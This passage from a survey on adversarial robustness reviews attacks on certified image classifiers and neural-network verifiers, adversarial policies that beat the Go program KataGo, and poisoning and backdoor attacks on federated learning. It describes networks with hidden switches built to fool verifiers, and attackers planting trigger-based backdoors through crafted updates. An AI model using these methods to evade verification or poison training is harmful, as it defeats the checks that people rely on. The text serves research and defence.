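A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A distance of 0.64 spread evenly over all of them changes each value by less than half a grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. RobustBench's ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value allows a distance of about 6.1, more than nine times as large. An attacker might also change only a 10 by 10 patch, which covers 0.2% of the picture. Changing each of the patch's 300 values by half the full range gives a distance of about 8.7.

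Adding enough noise for the certificate to cover the patch is unrealistic. With 100,000 copies, a radius of 8.7 requires σ to be at least 2.3, more than twice the range from black to white. The defender needs a theorem about a different perturbation set, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might lead to such theorems.

As Cullen and colleagues warned, the altered image can also receive a certificate of its own. Ghiasi and colleagues exploited this with their Shadow Attack, which looks for a change δ that places the image deep inside a wrong class ȳ:

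$$\max_{\delta}\; -\text{loss}(x+\delta,\bar{y}) - \lambda_c\,C(\delta) - \lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta) - \lambda_s\,D(\delta).$$

The loss used against smoothing is an average over 400 noisy copies, so the attack favours images whose copies agree on the wrong class. The penalty C limits the overall shift in colour, TV discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and D discourages changing red, green and blue by different amounts. No term directly limits distance. The attack produces smooth lightening and darkening that looks natural even when the distance is large. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and certified the label.

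The less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every image that the smoothed classifier gave an answer for. A version that changed red, green and blue equally succeeded on 98.5%. The table compares the average certified radius of ordinary images with the average for attacked images that were mislabelled.

| Images | Noise σ | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
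| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the false labels had larger certified radii than the true ones at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were barely larger at the lowest noise level and nearly 40% smaller at the two higher levels. The ImageNet attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

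The attack also worked on the 17 networks trained for 8/255 and on 17 others trained for 2/255. The larger networks trained for 8/255 gave certified wrong labels to an average of 32.7% of attacked images, but certified correct labels to only 28.8% of ordinary images. The other three groups showed the same pattern. A system that trusted certified labels more than uncertified ones would therefore make this attack more effective.

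Certificates can also guide an attacker's search. If an image has a certified radius of 0.64, no smaller change can alter its label, so the attacker can start at that distance. Once they have a certified image with a wrong label, they can move it up to its own radius back towards the original without losing that label. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) used certificates to find the smallest harmful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

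### Sampling error

A proof can account for sampling error by certifying a slightly smaller radius, but it cannot correct for a wrong perturbation set. If the classifier assigns 90,000 of 100,000 copies to class A, the lower bound on the probability of A is about 0.897, and the radius falls from 0.641 to about 0.632. With 1,000 copies and the same share assigned to A, the radius falls to about 0.56.

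Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of error, so an operator who certifies 10,000 images should allow for up to ten false certificates. Reducing the chance to one in a million would lower the radius in the example only from 0.632 to about 0.628, so operators have little reason to accept the higher risk in sensitive uses.

An attacker can still stop the system from answering. A change to the image just inside R can push the probability of A to barely above one half. The ideal smoothed classifier still returns A, but the vote is too close to call, so the program abstains. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the program abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear lead.

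### Rounding error

The proofs behind these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but the classifiers and most verifiers compute with limited precision. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the errors this can cause. In the common 64-bit format, computing 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ from left to right gives 0, while subtracting the large numbers first gives 2020.

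Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for images that change label inside the certified radius. They found the direction of the classifier's nearest boundary, moved the image that way by exactly the certified distance, and then tried thousands of values that differed only in their last digits. For verifiers that only return yes or no for a given distance, they first found a change that altered the label and then tested whether the verifier would certify that distance. None of these attacks could succeed if the arithmetic were exact.

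| Target | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear classifiers with random weights | about 50 |
| Linear digit classifiers (the worst of 45) | 23.24 |
| A verifier called β-CROWN, on a network with one hidden unit | 2.6 |
| A complete verifier, on an ordinary small digit network | 15.83 |

These rates overstate the practical danger. One image of a digit had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925 and changed label at a distance of 333.6087764918924. An attacker allowed a slightly larger change could have altered its label anyway. Many of the attacks also succeeded because the computer understated the size of the change. When Jin and colleagues measured that size with a guaranteed upper bound, the success rate fell to about 5% for the random classifiers and to at most 0.16% for the digit classifiers.

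Attacks on smoothed classifiers also succeeded on up to 21.11% of images, although the stated chance of a false certificate was 0.1%. That test used only 100 noisy copies per vote and tried up to 1,000 altered versions of each image, so many of the changed labels probably came from chance errors in the vote. With 10,000 copies per vote, the rate fell to 4.79%. The study did not separate chance errors from other causes.

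*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives clearer evidence that rounding affects smoothing. Voráček and Hein built a simple case with a certified radius of 1.26 but an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8, and showed how to use the same flaw to produce false certificates for CIFAR-10. Rounding errors can therefore be much larger than the last digit in deliberately constructed cases. Their corrected procedure runs at essentially the same speed for images stored as whole-number colour values, and its certificates were very similar to the old ones on the classifiers they tested.

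Jin and colleagues propose replacing every number in the calculation with a range that is sure to contain the true value. The computer rounds the lower end down and the upper end up at every step, and reports the lower end of the final range for the radius. This reduced the attack success rate on random linear classifiers to zero, but they tried the repair only on linear classifiers, and each operation has to handle two numbers instead of one. Subtracting a small fixed amount from the radius is not safe, because the error depends on the model and the data. The researchers could construct a linear classifier that failed even after they subtracted 0.1.

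### One proof, several programs

The same weights can also give different results in different software. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They took images that the verifier had certified and darkened each one until it was only just certifiable. They then used the verifier to find the most dangerous image in the perturbation set and randomly changed its colour values by up to 0.0000002 until the running network misclassified it.

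The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images from each of two collections on five implementations of the same network operations. It succeeded in 32 of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a fast method that had the largest rounding errors of the five. The final image was not necessarily within the certified distance of the undarkened picture, so an attacker would need the system to treat the darkened picture as the original.

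CROWN, an incomplete verifier, withstood this version of the attack. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, because its wide ranges left a buffer that happened to be larger than the rounding error. A complete verifier has no such buffer, so its more precise answers are easier to falsify. When the researchers could also choose the network's design and weights, they fooled CROWN on all five implementations.

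Jia and Rinard considered several repairs:

- Verifying a slightly larger perturbation set than necessary is cheap, but nobody knows in advance how much larger it has to be.
- Exact arithmetic would have to extend to the running network, and they knew of no deep learning library that offered it.
- Rounding every bound in the safe direction is more practical, but the proof then covers only the implementation it was written for. Switching to Winograd convolution or to less precise hardware can invalidate it.
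- Restricting weights and signals to multiples of fixed step sizes lets the program round away every small error. Such networks need their own training methods, which researchers have studied less.

### Networks built to fool the verifier

Rounding errors become much more serious if the attacker supplies the network. Zombori and colleagues added a hidden switch to a digit classifier. The switch contains a unit that adds a huge number, subtracts it again and adds 1. When the network runs, the huge numbers cancel first and the 1 remains. The verifier loses the 1 to rounding, so its calculation always shows the switch as off.

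The switch turned on when the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05, which never happened in the ordinary test images. It then changed every answer to the next digit, so a 3 became a 4. An attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.1 could cause errors on 100% of images, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the network without the switch.

Weights as large as 10¹⁷ would look suspicious, but the researchers could spread their effect over 20 or 50 layers. The disguised switch still fooled the verifier in more than 92% of cases with the smallest of the large numbers they tried, and in every case with larger ones.

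Zombori and colleagues propose changing every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value before verification, so that the two huge numbers no longer cancel exactly. In about half of cases this disables the switch. In the other half the switch still works, but the verifier can usually detect it, and in one such test the verifier found the problem on 98.3% of images. The network's accuracy did not change. But the inspector must either repeat the slow verification with several random changes or approve only the altered network. Zombori and colleagues expected that other numerical attacks would get past this defence.

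### Testing the verifiers

Ordinary programming errors can also produce false proofs, which are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, the tool Marabou certified every case in one set of tests. No other competitor could find a counterexample, but researchers later traced the result to a problem with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers on problems with known answers. They chose a point inside an image's perturbation set and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the network resist attack elsewhere. They then discarded any planted point that a stronger attack could find. The benchmark contains 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, mixed with ordinary cases so that developers cannot assume every case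 has a counterexample. It exposed bugs in the established verifiers Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) records that the α,β-CROWN team then proposed a version of the test for the next competition. Every case in this version has a counterexample, so a tool that reports a proof probably has a bug. These tests can reveal a faulty verifier, but passing them does not prove that a verifier's code is correct.

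*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest among 13 tools, which α,β-CROWN won. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. But the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the altered input had to lie exactly within the permitted set. A counterexample whose output missed the required result by no more than 0.0001 still earned full points, but it did not count against a tool that had reported a proof. The organisers ran every check with the same software version so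 that others could reproduce the results. They acknowledge that the result in a borderline case may still depend on how the machine rounds.

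## Superhuman Go programs and the opponents trained to beat them

Many attacks on image classifiers work because the defenders left some kind of change out of the perturbation set. A Go opponent cannot step outside the threat model in this way, because the rules allow only legal moves and a program has to answer all of them. By 2022 the best programs were far stronger than any human, but even a program this strong can lose to a weak player. Researchers trained an opponent that loses to amateurs but beat one of the strongest programs in more than 97% of games.

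### Why self-play seemed to promise robustness

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 by 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program. Its neural network takes a position and returns promising moves and an estimated chance of winning. Before each move, the program searches by trying out continuations and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. KataGo learns by playing against itself, which is called self-play. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the winner of each game.

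In practice, self-play gives a Go program only opponents that play much like itself, so positions that neither side would steer towards hardly appear in the training games. There was still reason to hope that self-play would remove easily found weaknesses. It resembles adversarial training, since each side gains by punishing the other's mistakes, and training should remove a weakness that makes the program lose games. Idealised forms of self-play also converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Other researchers had argued that Go becomes nearly transitive among skilled players, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A will also beat C.

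### Training the adversary

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, assumed an attacker who can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its weights or compute gradients through it. They trained an adversarial policy, a strategy for making one particular opponent play badly, as follows:

1. Start with a network that has random weights.
2. Let it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searches, use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
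3. Train the adversary only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. When it wins often enough, replace KataGo with a later version or allow KataGo more search.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It led KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

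They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different adversary, which won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of games against the unpatched program and 95.7% against the patched one. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Wang and colleagues put the computation used to train the adversary at 14% of that used to train KataGo, and a later recount by many of the same researchers put it at 10%.

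Amateurs beat the adversary, although it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. It therefore wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, not through general skill at Go.

### The blunder

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes what researchers call the cyclic attack. The adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few empty points left and cannot escape. But it plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

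KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99% for most of such a game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Search does not reliably prevent this error, because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, and a person could adapt better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used the strategy successfully against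 ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is a closed program, so keeping a network secret gives little protection if attackers can practise on an open one with the same weakness.

### Training on hand-built positions

In response to an early version of the study, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of self-play games from hand-built positions with a cyclic attack under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games even without search, and in all 50 test games with 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues resumed training the adversary against the patched networks, the adversary's win rate rose to 47% against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

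*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested networks that had received more than twice as much of this training. The table shows how new adversaries performed against each version. The last column compares the total computation used to train the adversary from random initialization with the total used to train the KataGo network.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate (%) | Adversary's computation (% of KataGo's) |
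|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47 | 13 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| December 2023 | Same adversary | 65,536 | 27 | 13 |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| May 2024 | Same adversary | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |

In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, a mistake a human player would not make. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, so one of the adversary's lost groups comes back to life. The mistake is odd because the network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule.

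In February 2024 the developers added positions from both December attacks to the training games. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. But the researchers soon produced another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring and beat the May network more often than its predecessor had beaten the December one.

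The 9% in the table also overstates the computation this last attack needed. The researchers started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), about 0.7% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network. Anyone who can start from an existing adversary needs only enough computation for the extra training.

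### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The hand-built positions covered only attacks that people had already noticed, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. While KataGo was being trained, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.

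KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against each adversary it trained on, and it remained resistant to earlier ones. The ninth adversary, which it had not trained on, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this adversary and the earlier ones took 26% as much computation as training the defended network.

The ninth adversary had trained extensively against this family of networks, so the researchers also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions. One won 81% of games at 512 visits, using 5% of the defended network's computation. The other won 91%, using 9%. When the defended network searched more, at 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%. Both stopped improving during training, although the ninth adversary's results show that an attack at high search was possible.

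All of these adversaries attacked a ring of stones, but details such as the shape of the stones inside it varied. These were a very large group in the second round and a small diamond in the ninth. A human player would see the same trick and use the same defence. KataGo had trained on thousands of games decided by a ring and still did not learn a rule that covered the next version. The image classifiers retrained on coloured masks had a similar limit, but a new colour is a visible change, whereas KataGo faced the same class of attack each time.

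The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With equal search, the undefended network the researchers started from won 66% of games against the final defended one. Robustness in Go doesn't require weaker play, since a perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit. Some of the weakening may come from the experiment's simplified training settings.

### A different architecture

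Nearly all the programs known to be vulnerable use, or probably use, convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page also notes that Go networks are generally weak when very large groups are in danger.

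Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned from games it played against itself, not from KataGo's games. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against one at 512 visits. After further training it won 78% at 65,536 visits, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation for the vulnerability. The compute figures are less informative because the transformer trained for only 563 GPU-days. The adversary's total training compute was 467% of that, and the further training alone took about 409 GPU-days, or 73%. A transformer trained for as long as KataGo might be harder or easier to attack.

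Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play instead, because a program that only plays copies of itself may settle on a flawed way of judging groups and never have to correct it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues later trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. They had each network play the original adversary 720 times from positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and in 23.91% against the one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. The weakness evidently does not require self-play. Perhaps it arises whenever such rings are rare in the training games, whether people or programs played them.

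The mixed design clearly helped against this adversary, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed design. KataGo's patched networks had done even better against known adversaries before new ones beat them, so the lower figure is not enough to conclude that the weakness is gone.

### Whether more search would close the gap

Deeper search gave KataGo substantial protection against some attacks. The gift adversary and the two independent adversaries from the nine-round experiment were effective at 512 visits but did much worse as KataGo searched further. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the research, suggested that the resulting loss lies too many moves ahead for the network to detect. If so, deeper search would sometimes find it.

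Extra search was less effective against the strongest cyclic attacks. Sixteen times as much search lowered the best adversary's win rate against the May 2024 network only from 75% to 56%. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly extra search lets KataGo beat a copy of itself that uses a fixed amount of search. KataGo needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat its own copy, even though the adversaries play ordinary Go badly.

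These results may also overstate how well search protects the networks. The adversaries that beat the December 2023 and May 2024 networks trained against at most 1,024 visits, because games against deeper search are expensive to generate. Attackers with more money could train against the visit count they intend to beat. They could also play repeatedly. The December 2023 network loses 27% of games at 65,536 visits, which gives it a 79% chance of losing at least one of five independent games.

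### Whether more varied training would close the gap

There is a better case for more varied training. Each known attack took little compute to block, which suggests that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually defend against all of them. Finding the attacks took much more compute. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 spent training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for faster ways to generate attacks, or using training methods that maintain a population of different strategies.

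Some evidence from simpler settings supports this. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that agents became more robust in a small game when they trained against opponents that probe for weaknesses but have no incentive to sabotage themselves. Nobody knows whether the result would hold in Go, which has far more positions.

How much variety Go would need depends on what is wrong with the network. A commenter discussing the online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concept of a living group, with one or two bugs that further training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that someone can always train a new adversary, however many the developers fix. The cyclic attacks are similar, which suggests the more hopeful case of a single missing concept. But nine rounds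 of examples did not teach the network that concept, and the gift attack exposed an unrelated error.

The amount of computation an attack needs is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computation against the first patched networks than against the undefended one, and thought that much more adversarial training might make attacks impractical. Against the network from the nine-round experiment, one of the independent adversaries passed a 60% win rate at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat undefended KataGo. The same network was much harder to beat when it searched more. The retraining needed to beat KataGo's official networks fell from 1,098 GPU-days for the December 2023 version to 293 for the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a slow training schedule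 and bad luck in the earlier run. Because runs vary this much, a failed or slow attack is poor evidence that a network has become safer.

Another option is to keep training the defender while it is under attack. In all these experiments, the adversary trained against a frozen network. With continued training, the adversary would have to adapt to a changing opponent, although the defender's operators would have to notice the attack in time.

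### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed a good deal since these tests. Its training site lists a new, larger network from April 2026. The developers have since released a transformer-based design that misreads complicated fights less often, according to *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis. Nobody appears to have published a test of either against newly trained adversaries. The earlier transformer's results are a reason not to assume that the new design solves the problem.

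观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone advantage. Commentators had thought even one win would be a success. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. By contrast, the expert who used the cyclic attack in Wang and colleagues' study gave KataGo a nine-stone advantage and won.

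A month later Ke Jie, a former champion who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo, said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes him describing the method as playing chaotic moves that draw the program along until it collapses. Ke evidently still regards the weakness as open, but he gave no win rates and did not say which versions had lost, so his remark does not establish how often the method works against the newest networks.

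## Training on data that an attacker can partly control

The attacks on KataGo exploited mistakes that the trained network already made. An attacker who supplies some of the training data can introduce new mistakes, an attack known as data poisoning. Some attackers want to make the model less accurate in general, while others want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or pattern of pixels.

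The central assumption is the share of the training data, or of the participants who provide it, that the attacker controls. Many studies of shared training assume far more attackers than a large service is likely to face, while studies of language models assumed that an attacker needed far more text than was necessary.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train one model together without handing over their data. Google uses it to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk, as Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues report in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021). Each round of training has three steps:

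1. A central server sends the current model to some or all of the participants.
2. Each participant trains the model briefly on their own data and sends back an update, which lists the change to every parameter.
3. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and applies the result to the model.

In federated learning, the server cannot check participants' data because it never sees the data. A malicious participant can train on false data or, with full control of the device, rewrite the update itself. Researchers call the second method model poisoning, and they use the term "Byzantine" for participants who may send anything. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule that combines updates as a weighted sum can tolerate even one Byzantine participant, because a large enough update outweighs all the others, however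 small the attacker's weight.

### Rules that resist extreme updates

Robust aggregation rules replace the plain average with something that a few extreme updates cannot move far:

- The median takes the middle value for each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, drops a fixed number from each end and averages the rest.
- Krum keeps one participant's whole update and discards the others. With n participants and up to f attackers, it picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
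- Norm-bounding shrinks any update that exceeds a set length, then averages them all.

Suppose ten participants each send a change to one parameter. If all are honest, the values are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 (four times), 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Each attacker replaces a participant who would have sent 1.0, and sends −100 instead. The trimmed mean drops the two lowest and two highest values. In the last column, the server limits every value to between −1.5 and 1.5 before averaging.

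| Attackers out of ten | Average | Trimmed mean | Median | Average with a limit of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −9.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −19.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −29.3 | −15.9 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −39.4 | −32.8 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

With two attackers, the trimmed mean drops both values of −100, along with the honest 1.2 and 1.3. The remaining six values add up to 5.5, so their mean is 0.92. With three attackers, one value of −100 remains after trimming, the six values add up to −95.5, and their mean is −15.9. The three attackers could make the mean as low as they liked by all sending more negative numbers. The server could trim four values from each end, but it would then average only two of the ten, which is the same as taking the median. A fifth attacker would lower the median to about −50.

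The limited average loses 0.25 with each attacker and never collapses. It does worse than the trimmed mean against one or two attackers but far better against three, so the better choice depends on how sure the server's operators are of the number of attackers.

In general, the median and the trimmed mean can tolerate just under half of the participants. Krum needs n − 2f to be greater than 2, as *Fall of Empires* (2019) notes, so it tolerates three attackers out of ten. Within the limit, errors grow gradually. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) showed that the error of a trimmed mean is roughly proportional to

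$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{kn}},$$

where α is the malicious share and k is the number of training examples each participant has. With 100 participants and 10,000 examples each, the second term is 0.001. It remains even without an attack. Ten malicious participants make the first term 0.001 as well, so they roughly double the error. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) adds that the median and trimmed mean are fast and work well for models with few parameters, but do not scale as well as possible to larger ones.

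### Small deviations within the limit

All of these guarantees depend on honest updates resembling one another. A trimmed mean that drops enough values always returns a number within the range of the honest values, but that range may be wide. In an example from *Fall of Empires*, three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though the attackers are a minority.

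Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that attackers can do serious damage without sending unusual updates. The attackers all send the same update, which differs from the average on every parameter by about one standard deviation, a typical distance for an honest value. They can estimate the average and the standard deviation from their own data. Some honest values lie further from the average, so the malicious ones don't stand out to a rule that looks for outliers. Krum often selects the malicious update, because in a model with a million parameters even the best honest update is far from the average on some of them.

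The researchers tested the attack on a small CIFAR-10 network with 51 participants, about ten of them malicious. Without an attack, the network was 59.6% accurate. They also tested Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to select a shortlist and then takes a trimmed mean. The reported falls must be relative to 59.6%, since accuracy could not drop by 66 percentage points from there. The last column is calculated on that basis.

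| Rule | Attackers tolerated out of 51 | Fall in accuracy (%) | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 28 | about 43 |
| Trimmed mean | 25 | 45 | about 33 |
| Bulyan | 12 | 52 | about 29 |
| Krum | 24 | 66 | about 20 |

All three robust rules did worse than plain averaging, even though the number of attackers was within each rule's limit. Krum lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of participants were malicious. Averaging did better because it dilutes the attack. If 20% of participants shift their values by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. But a server cannot safely go back to averaging, because an attacker could have one participant send a huge update.

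Smaller shifts were enough to plant a backdoor. With 12 malicious participants, adding a pattern to the corner of an image made the CIFAR-10 network give the attacker's chosen answer 81% to 95% of the time under the three robust rules, but 7% of the time under plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by four to eight points. Baruch and colleagues thought an operator training for a new task might not notice the drop.

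The participants in these experiments held random portions of the same dataset, so their honest updates differed only by chance. People and organisations with different data produce updates that vary more. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proved that the squared distance between the update chosen by a slightly modified Krum and the honest average is at most

$$\frac{6(n-f)}{n-2f}$$

times the average squared spread of the honest updates. For ten participants, this factor is 6.75 with one attacker, 10.5 with three and 18 with four. If the honest updates are twice as far apart, the bound on the squared distance is four times as large. In *ProDiGy* (2025), which tested ten participants with unlike data, three of them malicious, existing robust rules often fell to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Guessing does as well.

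A robust rule can also reduce accuracy more than the attack it is meant to stop. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) simulated six medical centres training a shared model on images of skin lesions. Under plain averaging, one attacker reduced the worst-performing honest centre's accuracy, averaged over the diagnoses, from 45.5% to 38.5%. Under Krum, it was 18.2% without an attack and 17.9% with one. Accuracy is probably this low because Krum discards the updates from five of the six centres in each round. Two attackers would exceed Krum's limit, since 6 − 2 × 2 is not greater than 2.

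### The share an attacker could realistically hold

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the usual experiments assume far too many attackers. Studies of attacks assumed up to 25% of participants were malicious, and studies of defences up to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean controlling 250 million phones. They put the realistic maximum at 0.1% for attackers who falsify data and 0.01% for those who break into devices and rewrite updates. At their estimate of about $25 per phone, 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost $2.5 million in phones alone, and 25% would cost $6.25 billion.

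At these shares, even plain averaging held up fairly well. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning by 0.1% of participants lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning by 0.01% lowered it to 82.9%. Model poisoning lowered accuracy more on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, from 85.4% to 76.4%. The study gives two conflicting sets of figures for a third dataset, of handwritten characters. With norm-bounding, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, which averages several updates chosen by Krum, the loss was at most about one point. It stayed below one point in most settings even when 1% of participants were malicious. The researchers left out ordinary Krum because its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 46.9% without an attack.

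Large services benefit from using only a few participants in each round. If the server picks 50 at random and 0.01% of all participants are malicious, 99.5% of rounds contain no attacker. The researchers also ran the strongest model poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants malicious. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm-bounding lost less than five points. When the malicious share was 10%, which is within the trimmed mean's theoretical limit, norm-bounding did better than the trimmed mean on the handwriting dataset. Norm-bounding also takes much less computation.

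These results are compatible with those of Baruch and colleagues, whose attackers held 2,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. For a keyboard with a billion users, the smaller figure is more convincing, although two of the four researchers who proposed it worked at Google, which runs Gboard. Their study covers only attacks that lower general accuracy, not backdoors, and it assumes that the operator can keep out fake accounts. If someone finds a way to register them in bulk, the malicious share could rise far above 0.1%.

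The argument changes for small groups, where a single attacker can be a large share of the participants, such as 17% in a group of six hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that falsified data had no effect in groups of organisations. They consider model poisoning unlikely there because the members have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their systems. Ordinary security and the threat of legal action mostly protect these groups, since the robust rules either cannot tolerate enough attackers or reduce accuracy too much.

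### Language models and the 250-document result

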